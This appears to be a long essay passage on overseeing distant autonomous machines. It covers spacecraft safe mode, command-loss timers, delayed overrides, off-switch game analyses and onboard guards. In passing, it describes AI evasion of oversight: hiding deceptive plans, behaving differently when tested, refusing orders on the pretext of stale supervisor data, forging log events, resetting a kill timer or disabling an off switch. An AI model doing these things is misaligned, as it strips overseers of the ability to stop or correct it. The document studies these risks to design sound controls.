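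Hobbs and colleagues provide a small example of such monitoring working in orbit. Their watchdog program used the internal activity of their pointing network to predict whether the network would meet its requirements. They prepared the watchdog with simulated data and tested it on flight data. About 1,250 seconds into the test, the satellite moved more than 30 degrees off target as it turned to avoid the Sun. The watchdog's prediction had begun to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes earlier.

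This was a prediction about competence, and the engineers could train the watchdog because they could measure success as an angle. Researchers have no such measure for intent. To train a detector for deceptive plans, they need examples they know are deceptive, and most of those come from models they have trained to deceive. Nobody knows how closely these examples resemble deceptive plans that arise without such training. If the detector flags nothing, the model may be honest or the detector may have missed a deceptive plan.

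A more promising use is to measure the evaluation differential. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers suppressed or strengthened a model's internal signs of test recognition and saw its safety-related behaviour change. Before launch, an auditor could run the same tests with and without recognition suppressed and compare the results. If the behaviour hardly changed, the ordinary tests would be more believable. The comparison's reliability would depend on how well recognition was suppressed, but it would address the question that cheema found unanswered.

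### A probe four light-years away

An interstellar probe makes all these difficulties worse. Suppose an AI-run probe travels to a star four light-years away at a tenth of the speed of light, staying silent for the whole 40-year journey to save power. It can't slow down, so when it arrives it is still covering the distance from the Earth to the Sun every 83 minutes. It finds a planet that may have life. It can pass close by and take superb pictures, at a small risk of hitting the planet, or stay well clear and take poor ones. Its makers have told it to stay clear of any planet that might have life.

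The AI's makers will not learn what it chose until four years after it makes the choice, and all their evidence about that choice has to come from before the launch. They need to know whether the AI is competent to recognise signs of life that nobody has ever seen, and whether, after training that rewarded good pictures, it would give up the best ones it could ever take. By the rule of three, they would need 120 years of testing without a failure to expect no more than one failure on the way.

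Even if they are satisfied with their tests, they still have to ask whether the AI that arrives will be the one they tested. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI could store complex values digitally and preserve them accurately for a very long time, using error correction to repair small faults and widely separated copies to survive large ones. They were writing about institutions, which they thought could become so stable that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action would disrupt them, but the same reasoning applies to a probe.

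The arithmetic supports them on storage. At the rate assumed earlier for a model of 70 billion weights, one flipped bit in a trillion each day, an uncorrected copy would collect about 16,000 wrong bits over 40 years. A probe could instead carry three copies, compare them daily and restore any bit on which one copy disagrees with the other two. An error would then survive only if the same bit flipped in two copies on the same day. The chance of this happening at all during the journey is about one in 20 million. But the calculation treats the flips as unrelated, and a small probe can't keep its copies far enough apart to protect them all from one large dust impact.

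Formation Research, a group concerned with harmful situations that could become permanent, accepts the claim about error correction but sees the resulting stability as a danger. If the tests missed a flaw in the AI's goals, error correction would preserve the flaw all the way to the star. The group suggests limiting this stability through measures such as regular resets, a built-in end to the system's working life, and random noise added to the weights, though it concedes that the noise would probably make the AI worse at everything else. These measures make sense for a system that people want to stop from ruling indefinitely, but they would be little help to the probe, which has one decision to make and needs to be at its best when it arrives.

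Another objection is that error correction needs a definition of an error. This is easy for a stored bit, because the original value is correct. *Increasingly bizarre typos?* grants that an AI could make its computing errors as rare as it liked, but points out that "error" is much vaguer when applied to human-like thinking. A probe could have every weight intact and still interpret "might have life" differently after reading its own notes from 40 years of travel. Comparing the three copies would not reveal this change, because all three would agree.

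Its makers could prevent some of this by freezing the weights and erasing its notes before arrival. The AI would then be close to the one they tested, but it would face an unfamiliar planet having learned nothing on the way. If they let it learn, it might understand the planet correctly, but they would have tested it before 40 years of changes that nobody checked. Hobbs and colleagues expect that spacecraft which train themselves in flight will have to depend heavily on onboard watchdogs and fixed limits, because so little testing can be done before launch.

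## Overriding a machine with old information

The makers of the interstellar probe could never override its decision. Most supervisors of distant machines can send commands, but by the time a command arrives, the telemetry it was based on is minutes, hours or days old. How much this matters depends on the kind of override.

Under direct control, a person steers the machine continuously and watches the result. With a veto, the machine proposes an action and waits for an answer. An abort stops an action that has begun, and a correction repairs the results.

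| Kind of override | When it works | Example for a Mars rover |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | The person sees the result almost at once | None |
| Veto before action | The action can wait for an answer | The choice of next month's destination |
| Abort during action | The action outlasts the correction time | A week-long series of drives, but not a single drive |
| Correction afterwards | People can still undo the damage | A wrong turn, but not a fall |

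A veto can work despite any delay, as long as the action can wait. If the machine needs approval before it acts, a lost message only delays the action. If it goes ahead unless somebody objects by a deadline, it will treat a lost objection as consent, and the deadline has to allow for the full correction time.

An abort can also arrive at a bad moment. Suppose an orbital data centre is avoiding another satellite with two engine burns, one to leave its orbit and one to return. A stop command between the burns would leave it on a path that nobody has checked. Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five people who work in space robotics for *Robot, Take the Joystick*. One said their company let humans abort its machine's operations so that people would trust it more, but admitted that a badly timed abort could "put the whole scenario at higher risk".

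### Moving, waiting and moving again

Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began experimenting with delayed control in the early 1960s. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (1963), they measured how long people took to pick up a small block with a remote gripper at delays of up to 3.2 seconds. In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (1965), Ferrell reported that most operators independently adopted the same strategy of making a move, waiting to see its result, and moving again.

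Black (1970), a student of Sheridan's, tested this with a more capable arm in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*. Black delayed the operators' video by 3.5 seconds by recording it on one machine and playing the same tape back on a second. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg. All three moved and then waited without being told to, and they took about ten times as long as they did without the delay. Each wait added slightly more than 3.5 seconds.

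A task with 12 waits would lose 42 seconds at that delay. With a 40-minute round trip to Mars, it would lose eight hours.

The strategy also depends on seeing what has gone wrong. Black's operators sometimes pressed the mechanical hand down so hard that it could not move sideways. Because they couldn't feel the pressure, they could waste several rounds before they discovered the reason.

Force feedback, which sends the pressure back to the operator's hand, only works over a fast link. Sheridan explains in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Robotics* that continuous force feedback makes the control unstable if it arrives late. The late push jolts the operator's hand after the operator has stopped, which moves the machine again. Schmaus, Leidner and colleagues say in *Continued Advances in Supervised Autonomy User Interface Design for METERON SUPVIS Justin* that this kind of control requires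 a delay of less than one second.

Ferrell and Sheridan proposed in IEEE Spectrum (1967) giving the machine goals instead of motions, an approach they called supervisory control. A computer at the far end uses its own sensors to reach each goal, so the operator waits once per goal rather than once per movement.

The human's part is still valuable because dividing a task well makes it much easier for the machine. In one of the paper's examples, a gripper has to move block A on a ten-by-ten grid, but block B is in the way. A computer planning the whole task at once would have to consider two million arrangements of the gripper and blocks. If a person splits the task into "move B aside" and "move A", the computer has to consider only 20,000 for each part.

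People are less willing to hand over work to a machine they doubt. In a simulation at the same laboratory, operators could leave parts of a task to automatic routines. When a routine was unreliable, they kept calling up the display to check on it. Over a long link, each check brings back the delay that the routine was supposed to avoid.

Schmaus and colleagues describe a 2009 test in which an astronaut on the International Space Station directed a Canadian rover on Earth. The astronaut studied telemetry files, wrote a list of commands and sent it, after which nobody could intervene. The rover completed six such lists in three hours, and the astronaut came to trust it more and ask for less data. Asking for less data is convenient, but supervisors of a machine that gave misleading reports would be giving up evidence they might need.

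*Space teleoperation through time delay* (Sheridan, 1993) reviewed 30 years of this research. By then, the options ranged from machines that took over only when they touched something to machines that carried out larger tasks alone. Mars rovers are an example of the second kind. Their supervisors have given up direct control and instead choose the goals, veto plans in advance and correct mistakes later.

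### How fast a problem can grow

Black's blocks stayed where they were while the operators waited, but many faults get worse during a delay. A battery, for example, may produce more heat as it gets hotter.

Control theory gives a limit for the simplest way of dealing with such a problem, called proportional feedback, in which the correction is always a fixed multiple of the last measured disturbance. If *x* is the size of the disturbance, *a* its natural rate of growth, *k* the strength of the correction and *T* the total delay, then

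*rate of change of x = a × (x now) − k × (x as it was T ago)*

If *k* is smaller than *a*, the disturbance outgrows the correction. If *k* is too large, the correction goes on pushing after the disturbance has disappeared and creates a bigger one in the opposite direction. When *a* × *T* is 0.5, any *k* between 1 and about 2.5 times *a* will work. When it is 0.9, the upper limit is only about 1.17 times *a*. At 1 there is no workable value left, so supervisors can hold the disturbance only if

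*a × T < 1*

A disturbance that grows at rate *a* becomes about 2.7 times as large in a time of 1 ÷ *a*. With a 40-minute round trip, that growth must take more than 40 minutes, which means the disturbance must take more than about 28 minutes to double. The total delay also includes the time people spend thinking and waiting for a contact window. For a Mars rover with a 20-hour correction time, the 2.7-fold growth would have to take more than 20 hours.

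Supervisors can exceed this limit if they can predict how the disturbance will grow. They work out how large it will be when their command arrives, send a single correction of that size, and wait to see what remains. If *a* × *T* is 3, the disturbance grows 20-fold during the delay, so each correction has to be accurate to within 5 percent or the leftover error will grow faster than they can remove it. That may be possible for a well-understood battery. But a fault that doubles every hour grows a million-fold in 20 hours, so the correction would have to be accurate to one part in a million, and nobody can predict a fault that precisely.

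Sheridan describes how a computer can draw a remote arm's predicted position over the delayed picture, so that the operator can make several moves before stopping to wait. This saves time only while the computer's model of the arm and its surroundings is right. The drawing would not have shown Black's operators that the hand was stuck unless the model had included the pressure on the table.

### Did the command arrive?

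A command can also get lost, and no exchange of messages can make both sides certain of what the other will do. Suppose an under-ice vehicle is near the end of its dive and briefly within range of the ship's sound signals. The hole where it should surface is closing, so the team tells it to use another. The ship should move to the new hole only if the vehicle has received the command, and the vehicle should change course only if the ship will be there to meet it.

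The vehicle receives the message and confirms it, but can't verify that the confirmation reached the ship. The ship can acknowledge the confirmation, but the same problem then applies to the acknowledgement. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem, after two generals who will win only if they attack together, and whose messengers may be captured.

The proof that it has no solution is short. Suppose some exchange of messages guarantees agreement, and take the shortest one that does. Its last message might get lost. The sender can't know whether it did, so the sender will act the same way in either case. The receiver must then do the same, or the two would sometimes disagree. The exchange would therefore guarantee agreement even without its last message, which contradicts the assumption that it was the shortest.

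Certainty is rarely necessary in practice. If each message has a one-in-ten chance of getting lost, independently of the others, five copies will all fail only once in 100,000 attempts. During a blackout, however, every copy fails for the same reason, so engineers try to ensure that a lost message does no harm. For example, the vehicle could go to the new hole as soon as it receives the message, while the ship leaves two people with a sledge at the old hole in case it doesn't.

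An override should likewise take effect when it arrives, without waiting for further confirmation. The machine's reply then only informs the supervisors. The reply can take up to 44 minutes to reach them after they send a command to Mars, and until it does, they have to plan both for the machine having carried out the command and for it not having received it.

### Four commands that harmed missions

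A command that arrives intact may still do damage. In November 1982, the Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for more than six years, and its batteries were wearing out. Controllers sent it new instructions for charging them, which overwrote data that the lander needed to point its antenna at Earth. They tried to contact it for months without success.

In 1988, while the Soviet probe Phobos 1 was on its way to Mars, a controller left a single character out of a series of commands. By the usual account, the computer that should have checked the commands was out of order, and the controller sent them anyway. The mistake set off a routine that engineers had used for ground tests and left in the probe's permanent memory. The routine switched off the system that kept the probe's solar panels facing the Sun, and the batteries ran down.

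NASA's Mars Global Surveyor orbiter failed more slowly. In June 2006 its controllers wrote an update to the wrong place in its memory, and for five months nothing seemed wrong. On 2 November, after a routine command to move the solar panels, the orbiter reacted as if a panel were stuck and turned so that the Sun shone directly on one of its two batteries. NASA's review board thought the battery had overheated, the software had wrongly treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and stopped charging it, and both batteries had run flat within hours. The June mistake had also disrupted how the orbiter pointed its antenna, so it could not report its condition.

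On 21 July 2023, a set of planned commands turned Voyager 2's antenna two degrees away from Earth, and contact stopped. About ten days later, NASA's antennas picked up a faint carrier signal, which showed that the probe was still working. Engineers then used their most powerful transmitter, near Canberra, to send a command to turn the antenna back. The command took 18.5 hours to arrive, and the engineers waited another 18.5 hours to learn that it had worked. If it had failed, the probe would have corrected its own pointing in October, during a preprogrammed reset.

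These errors were mistakes in preparing the commands, and old information was not the main cause of any of them. A faster link would hardly have helped Viking 1 or Voyager 2, because the commands themselves cut the link. The Mars Global Surveyor error left the orbiter unable to use its antenna just when it needed it. SOHO's operators had a round-trip delay of only about ten seconds when they switched off the gyroscope that was working correctly.

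Some of the people Smith and colleagues interviewed trusted human operators less than they trusted the machine. One feared operators "grabbing the stick and going haywire" and using up the propellant. But four accidents in 41 years don't tell us how often human commands do harm, because controllers also sent a vast number of harmless commands in that time, and a human command rescued Voyager 2. None of the four machines carried an AI that could have judged its orders, so the accidents don't show that such an AI would have done better.

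### Whether a machine may refuse

An AI that understood its own condition could have refused at least some of these commands. Game theory can help with the harder question of whether it should be free to do so. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that wants to do whatever is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

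Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that being switched off is worth 0. Acting alone is then worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the human judges the action correctly with probability *q*, waiting has the value

*0.6 × 10 × q − 0.4 × 10 × (1 − q) = 10q − 4*

Waiting is worth 6 if the human is always right, because the robot then gets all the good outcomes and none of the bad. Its value falls to 1, which is less than acting alone, if the human decides by tossing a coin. Waiting is better only if *q*, the probability that the human is right, is greater than 0.6.

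That threshold equals the robot's own confidence in the action. Whenever the possible gain and loss are equal and the action is more likely good than bad, the robot does better by waiting only if the human is more likely than the robot to be right. A robot that is 90 percent sure would defer only to a human who is right more than 90 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give the child an off switch.

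Supervisors judge less accurately when their information is old. Suppose they are right 90 percent of the time with fresh information, but each hour there is a 5 percent chance that something changes aboard and leaves them right only 50 percent of the time.

| Age of the information | Chance that the supervisors are right | Value of waiting for them |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0.90 | 5.0 |
| 20 hours | 0.64 | 2.4 |
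| 27 hours | 0.60 | 2.0 |
| 46.5 hours | 0.54 | 1.4 |

At a delay of 27 hours, waiting is worth no more than acting alone, and at the longest delay calculated earlier for the under-ice vehicle, it is worth less. These percentages are invented, and they leave out any losses from waiting. If waiting loses a day's work worth 1, the supervisors have to be right more than 70 percent of the time to justify it. They fall below that level after about 14 hours.

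The robot is willing to wait only because it is uncertain about what people want. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too sure has less reason to accept correction from someone it considers irrational, while one that is too unsure keeps asking and is of little use. A machine with its own sensors poses a further difficulty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the action. They note that a robot with another source might disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

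### When each side knows something different

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption. In its main example, an AI assistant has a program for deleting some files. The human knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the AI knows whether the program was written for the old or the new one. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program is worth 0.

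| | Program for the old system | Program for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human's best policy is to say yes only on the new system, and the average result is 1. If the AI runs the old program without asking and asks only about the new one, the average rises to 1.75, because the human can infer from the question which program the AI has and avoid the −5. The AI bypasses the human half the time, although both want the same thing and neither makes a mistake.

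Supervisors of a distant machine are in a similar position. An orbital data centre has current battery readings, while its supervisors may know that another satellite is about to change course. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side has all the information the other has, the two can get the best possible results by letting that side make every decision. An AI that could send its supervisors everything it observed could therefore always defer to them without worsening the results. A delay prevents this even on a high-bandwidth link, because the AI keeps making observations after it sends each message.

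Giving the human more information can make the AI less deferential. In a variant of the example, the human knows only roughly which system the computer runs, and the AI always asks before running a program. When the human learns the exact version, the best average result rises from 1 to 1.33, but achieving it requires the AI to run one type of program without asking. Garber and colleagues don't know how common such cases are in practice, but supervisors can't assume that better telemetry alone will make a machine more likely to accept their commands.

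### The assumption that the machine's goals are sound

Both games give the human and the machine the same payoff. People want an override largely in case that is false.

Suppose a training mistake has left the machine valuing the completed action at +10 even when it costs people 10. The machine then always values acting alone at 10, but values waiting for a human with perfect judgement at only 6, because that human would stop it 40 percent of the time. It therefore has no reason to wait, even though waiting is worth 6 to people and acting alone is worth only 2.

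In 2018, Ryan Carey raised a related objection to the original game. He argued that an error in how programmers specify the machine's goals can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey suggested looking for designs in which obedience depends on less being correct, for example only one small part of the machine that people have verified.

The objection is stronger when the machine is far from its supervisors. A machine with sound goals may refuse a command because the supervisors' information is 27 hours old. A machine with bad goals can give the same reason, and the information often will be old. The supervisors would receive the same message from either machine and could not tell the two machines apart without independent evidence. The off-switch game is therefore useful for showing what is lost through a delay, but it is a poor basis for letting an AI decide which commands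 to obey.

### Refusals that people can check

A machine can still refuse some commands under fixed rules that don't depend on the AI's opinion of what is best. Simple software outside the AI's control can apply these rules, and supervisors can work out beforehand which commands it will refuse.

| Check | What it refuses | Accident it might have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax check | A command that is not correctly formed | Probably none of the four |
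| Memory protection | A change to memory outside the permitted area | Viking 1, Mars Global Surveyor |
| Ban on test commands in flight | A command meant only for the ground | Phobos 1 |
| Pointing check | A turn away from Earth with no planned return | Voyager 2 |
| Expiry time | A command that arrives too late | None |

Phobos 1 carried out a command with a missing character, so its computer must have recognised the command as valid. A syntax check aboard would probably have passed it too, and only a rule about the command's effect could have stopped it. The checking program on the ground might have caught the mistake because it could compare the command with what the controllers intended.

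An expiry time addresses a different problem, that of commands that were right when people wrote them but are out of date when they arrive. The supervisors might mark an order to drive as valid only until noon, so that a copy held overnight in a relay orbiter's memory has no effect when it arrives the next day. The expiry time must be late enough to allow for ordinary delays and early enough to exclude conditions that the supervisors haven't considered.

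A command's age is only a rough guide to whether it is out of date, since a rover may sit unchanged for a week or get stuck within a minute. A more precise check would use the numbered events in the machine's log. Supervisors would include in each command the number of the last event they had seen. If the machine had since recorded a serious event, from a list people fixed in advance, it would hold the command and report why. The AI must not be able to write to this log, or it could invent an event to avoid an order.

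Every check will sometimes block a command that the machine needs, especially after a fault. A spacecraft that has lost power may restart with its clock wrong and reject every new command as expired. A few recovery commands should therefore have no expiry time. Supervisors also need a way to resend a refused command with an instruction to skip the check that blocked it, although this takes another round trip and an intruder with the right keys could do the same.

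If the AI notices a danger that no fixed rule covers and the command can wait, it could send its objection, hold the command until the supervisors reply, and then do as they say. The AI should not be free to delay an order to stop, because the supervisors may be sending it after losing confidence in the AI. To avoid a badly timed abort, engineers can list in advance the points at which each operation is safe to interrupt. The data centre that was avoiding another satellite would then finish its second burn before stopping, whether or not its AI agreed.

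## Stopping without waiting for a human

When a hazard can develop in less than the correction time, the machine must be able to stop itself. Spacecraft have done this for decades with safe mode and the command-loss timer. Engineers are now adding onboard guards, which check an AI's commands before the machine carries them out.

### Safe mode

Safe mode is a minimal state that a spacecraft enters after a fault to survive while it waits for instructions. Onboard software compares readings with fixed limits and triggers safe mode when, for example, the battery voltage drops too low, a computer restarts or the craft loses track of which way it is facing. The software then cancels planned activities and switches off the instruments and other nonessential equipment. The radio receiver, the essential heaters and the equipment that controls orientation stay on.

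A solar-powered craft needs sunlight first, so it uses light sensors on several sides to find roughly where the Sun is and turns its panels towards it. It also has to point an antenna at Earth. At Jupiter this is fairly easy, because Earth never appears more than about 12 degrees from the Sun. At Mars the angle can exceed 40 degrees, so the craft must find Earth's direction from the stars or use an antenna with a very wide beam, which slows the link. When NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter went into safe mode after a computer restart, it initially transmitted at 40 bits per second, according to JPL's *Orbiter puts itself into precautionary mode*. At that rate, a one-megabyte log would take 56 hours to send. The team soon commanded the orbiter to transmit more than 10,000 times faster.

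Spacecraft enter safe mode often. Pujari, Imken and Lightsey (2019) use a database of 240 safe mode events on 21 interplanetary spacecraft. *Missed Thrust Events in Deep Space Trajectories* (2019), a blog post by Gereshes about the original analysis of that data, puts the chance of entering safe mode within 200 days at 60 percent. If the daily chance were constant, a spacecraft would enter safe mode about once every seven months.

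Many of the causes are harmless, but stopping still interrupts a mission's work. Lakdawalla (2007) reports in *Cassini went into safe mode, but everything is OK* that a cosmic ray tripped a power switch on the Saturn probe Cassini in September 2007, 21 minutes after it began sending home data from a flyby. Safe mode disrupted the transmission and cancelled the rest of the planned activities. The team running the Kepler space telescope allowed for up to 12 days of lost science a year from such events, according to *Kepler experienced safe mode event* (2010).

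One machine's safe mode can also affect others. In December 2016, the Mars Odyssey orbiter went into safe mode because its software could not reliably determine where Earth and the Sun were. Design World's *Orbiter Recovering From Precautionary Pause In Activity* (2016) reports that this interrupted relay service for the rovers on the surface. Supervisors who rely on a relay to correct a rover may therefore need more time to do so than they had planned.

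On an AI-run craft, safe mode should switch off the AI as well. Otherwise, a faulty AI would be in charge of recovering from its own fault.

### The command-loss timer

Safe mode responds to faults that the craft can detect, but the craft may be unable to tell a broken receiver from a week in which Earth sent no commands. An onboard command-loss timer resets with each valid command and starts a preset response if none arrives for a set time. The software typically switches to a backup receiver or another antenna, and may also put the craft into safe mode.

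Voyager 2's timer was set to about a week. In April 1978 its controllers were busy with a problem on Voyager 1 and forgot to send Voyager 2 anything. The timer expired and the probe switched to its backup receiver, which had a fault and could pick up only a narrow, drifting band of frequencies. The software later switched back to the main receiver, which soon failed for good. The controllers then had to wait another week for the timer to switch the probe to the backup again, which it has used ever since. The timer had started the trouble by expiring needlessly, but without it the probe would have remained unable to receive commands.

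A timer has to be longer than the longest ordinary gap between commands and shorter than the time the craft can safely go without receiving one. Suppose a team sends one command a day, and each attempt independently has a one-in-ten chance of failing. A timer of just over two days expires needlessly when two attempts in a row fail.

| Timer setting | Average time until a needless expiry | Longest wait after a receiver fails |
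|---|---|---|
| Just over 2 days | 110 days | 2 days |
| Just over 3 days | 3 years | 3 days |
| Just over 5 days | 300 years | 5 days |
| Just over 7 days | 30,000 years | 7 days |

By this calculation, a week is very cautious. But missed commands often have a common cause, as they did on Voyager 2, so the real intervals would be much shorter.

The right timer setting can also change during a mission. NASA built the twin STEREO solar observatories with a timer that restarts each spacecraft after 72 hours without a command. That suited a mission planned to last two years. Eight years after launch, the Sun was about to block the link to STEREO-B for far longer than 72 hours, so in autumn 2014 the team let the timer expire as a test. The observatory restarted, but its signal was faint and soon vanished, and NASA didn't hear from it again for almost two years. The last telemetry suggested that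 a faulty gyroscope unit was indicating a spin that wasn't happening.

The timer also lets supervisors stop an AI-run machine when they suspect that an intruder or the AI is blocking their stop commands. They can send nothing and let the timer expire. An orbital data centre might run its model only while a signed permission arrives each day, so that withholding it would stop the model within 24 hours. The timer's own circuit would have to check the signature, because an AI that could reset the timer could keep itself running. However, a day-long fault at the ground stations would also stop a model that was working properly.

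### The onboard guard

An onboard guard is a simple, separate system that blocks or replaces the AI's commands when the machine is about to cross a fixed limit. Engineers call this approach runtime assurance. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes safe mode as a rudimentary form of it. The main difference is that safe mode usually begins after something has gone wrong.

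In the simplest design, the AI proposes a command and a monitor calculates the state the machine would be in after carrying it out. If a simple backup controller could still keep the machine within its permitted states from there, the command goes through. Otherwise, the backup takes over. The AI may be too complicated to verify, so engineers verify the monitor and the backup instead.

Take a space telescope whose camera would be damaged by pointing within 45 degrees of the Sun. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint* (2026) defines the safety margin as the instrument's angle from the bright object minus the half-angle of the forbidden cone. A telescope 60 degrees from the Sun therefore has a margin of 15 degrees. Whether that is enough depends on how fast it is turning. If it turns towards the Sun at speed *v*, can slow down by at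 most *b* in each second, and has a guard that checks every *t* seconds, it may continue only while

*margin > v × t + v² ÷ (2 × b)*

If the telescope is turning at half a degree per second and can slow by 0.01 degrees per second each second, it needs 12.5 degrees to stop. With one check per second, it can turn another half a degree between checks, so the guard has to take over about 58 degrees from the Sun. If the guard waited until 45 degrees, the telescope would stop at 32.5 degrees, inside the cone. At one degree per second, braking alone would take 50 degrees, so a limit on angle has to account for speed.

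Instead of halting the telescope, which is crude, a guard can filter commands, changing each one only as much as the limits require. If the AI tried to swing the telescope across the cone to reach a star on the far side, a filter could steer the telescope around the edge. *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (McQuinn, 2024) simulates a filter that also enforces limits on power, heat, turning speed, structural stress and communication with the ground.

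With so many limits, some can conflict. For example, the battery may be nearly flat when the satellite can charge it only by pointing the telescope 43 degrees from the Sun. McQuinn's filter then relaxes limits in order of priority. People have to choose that order beforehand, which here means deciding whether they would rather lose the camera or the satellite. A filter like this also needs more calculation than a rule to brake, so there is more room for error.

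### A flight test with a watchdog and a guard

Hobbs and colleagues combine guards with the staged ground tests and the performance-predicting watchdog described earlier. Some of their guards only prevent a particular harm, such as a collision. Others hand the whole task to a simpler controller, which avoids losing days in safe mode but requires a second controller good enough to finish the task.

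The neural network in their flight test chose directions for a small satellite to face, and the satellite's ordinary control system did the turning. A guard at this level can change the chosen direction or switch to another controller. It can't directly limit the force of a turn, so it tends to intervene earlier than necessary.

In orbit, the network dropped its target when the Sun came too close to the target. The satellite's orientation was usually within five degrees of its simulated orientation, and the differences were largest while it settled after big turns. A guard that relied on those simulations would need extra margin then.

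However, the network had learned to avoid the Sun by itself, and Hobbs and colleagues leave the guard's performance for a later paper. So the published results don't show whether the guard would have stopped a network that turned the wrong way. They do suggest that a watchdog's warning is a poor reason to stop automatically. The prediction fell because the satellite was about to miss its target, which was the right choice. A rule that replaced the network at the first warning would have removed a controller that was working properly.

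### Destroying a rocket automatically

Onboard equipment can already destroy a rocket without waiting for a human. A rocket that veers off course may threaten a town, so launch sites require a way to shut down its engines or destroy it. Traditionally, an officer on the ground watched the tracking data and sent the order by radio. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*, this left only 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide, and rushed decisions could destroy rockets needlessly. At two kilometres per second, a rocket travels five kilometres in that time.

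An autonomous unit aboard the rocket decides whether to end the flight. Before launch, people load it with rules about where the rocket may go. In flight, it tracks the rocket's position using satellite navigation and motion sensors, and ends the flight if the rocket breaks a rule. In NASA's *Range Safety Group Sets Sights on Autonomous Flight Systems Policy* (2016), programme manager Chuck Loftin said the community was "getting away from 'man-in-the-loop' type systems". Mobility Engineering Technology reports that vehicles launching from US federal sites have had to carry such a unit since 2025.

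Since March 2026, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, has done all its launch and re-entry licensing under rules known as Part 450 (FAA, 2020; FAA, 2026). Where a failure could do the most harm, the rules require the onboard part of the flight safety system to have a reliability of 0.999 at 95 percent confidence. The FAA's draft guidance, *Reduced Reliability Flight Safety System Design, Test, and Documentation* (2025), explains how the required reliability depends on the expected casualties, the average number of people a given failure would kill or seriously injure.

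| Expected casualties if the failure happens | Required reliability |
|---|---|
| More than 0.01 | 0.999 |
| Between 0.001 and 0.01 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 or less | No system required |

By the rule of three, proving a reliability of 0.999 through trials alone would take about 3,000 activations without a failure. The technical standard for US launch ranges, published by the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center (TRMC), treats the requirement as met if builders follow its design rules, test the components thoroughly and check the whole system before flight. This is reasonable, but it means the figure rests partly on engineering judgement.

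That standard also requires the termination system to work without any other system on the vehicle, and a failure elsewhere must not disable it. It needs its own power. Its duplicate parts should sit as far apart as possible, for instance on opposite sides of the rocket, so that one explosion can't destroy both. Builders may share a component with another system only if range officials approve and the sharing doesn't reduce reliability. These rules would suit a guard for an AI because they don't require anyone to predict why the main computer will fail.

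These priorities might not suit a distant probe. The standard forbids any single fault that could trigger the system and endanger people, but a launch company may accept one that would destroy only its rocket. The FAA's draft guidance does count a needless termination against a system's reliability. For a probe with nobody nearby, a needless stop may be the worst thing the guard could do.

### When stopping is not safe

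Cassini fired its engine for 96 minutes on 1 July 2004 to enter orbit around Saturn. Without that burn it would have flown past. A radio signal took 84 minutes to reach Earth, so if the engine had stopped after ten minutes, a reply could not have arrived until 178 minutes after the burn began, or 82 minutes after it should have ended.

For such burns, engineers switch off or loosen the fault responses that would abort the manoeuvre, but keep those that help to complete it, such as changing to a backup computer and restarting the engine. An overheating instrument might justify safe mode at other times, but during the burn it would be better to let the instrument fail. A limit that is too strict, like the one that shut down NEAR's engine, can do more harm than the fault it was meant to catch.

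Continuing isn't always possible either. In December 2010 the Japanese probe Akatsuki began a 12-minute burn to enter orbit around Venus. Its engine malfunctioned, the probe swung out of position, and its computer stopped the burn after less than three minutes. Akatsuki flew past Venus and had to wait five years to try again, when it reached orbit using its small thrusters. The main engine was badly damaged, so ignoring the fault might not have saved the first attempt.

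Electric engines are a milder case. Their thrust is so weak that they have to run for weeks or months, and Pujari notes in *A Statistical Analysis and Predictive Modeling of Safing Events for Interplanetary Spacecraft* that missions using them need continuous thrust to meet their objectives. A few days in safe mode do no immediate harm, but the spacecraft may miss its destination if it doesn't make up the lost thrust.

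A faulty submersible in open water can drop a weight and float up to be collected. Beneath an ice shelf hundreds of metres thick, it would float up against the ice and be stuck there as its battery ran down. The British research vehicle Autosub2 was lost in February 2005 after becoming trapped under an Antarctic ice shelf. Under an ice shelf, the safe response is usually to go back the way the vehicle came, so the guard has to intervene while the vehicle still has enough power to return.

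A vehicle that turns back at half charge can still run out of power before it reaches open water. If it has 24 hours of power and travels at one metre per second through the water, and a current of 0.2 metres per second carries it inwards, it will be 52 kilometres in after 12 hours. On the way out, against the current, it will cover only 35 kilometres before the battery is flat, leaving it 17 kilometres from open water. The guard should have turned it round after 9.6 hours. If the current flowed outwards instead, the vehicle could go on for 14.4 hours before turning back, so the guard needs a reasonable estimate of the current as well as the battery's charge.

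A nuclear reactor needs some of its equipment to keep running after it shuts down. Just after the chain reaction ends, radioactive material in the fuel still produces about 6 percent of the reactor's full heat. For a one-megawatt reactor on the Moon, that is about 60 kilowatts. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then disabled their cooling and three of them melted down. A guard that cut power to everything could cause the same kind of accident. The guard should stop the reaction but leave the cooling on, or the reactor should be small enough to cool without pumps.

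An orbital data centre is easier to make safe if its builders keep the AI model separate from the software that flies the satellite. The guard can then shut down the model while the simple flight software keeps the panels facing the Sun and avoids collisions. If the model also flies the satellite, shutting it down leaves the satellite uncontrolled.

### False alarms and harm within the limits

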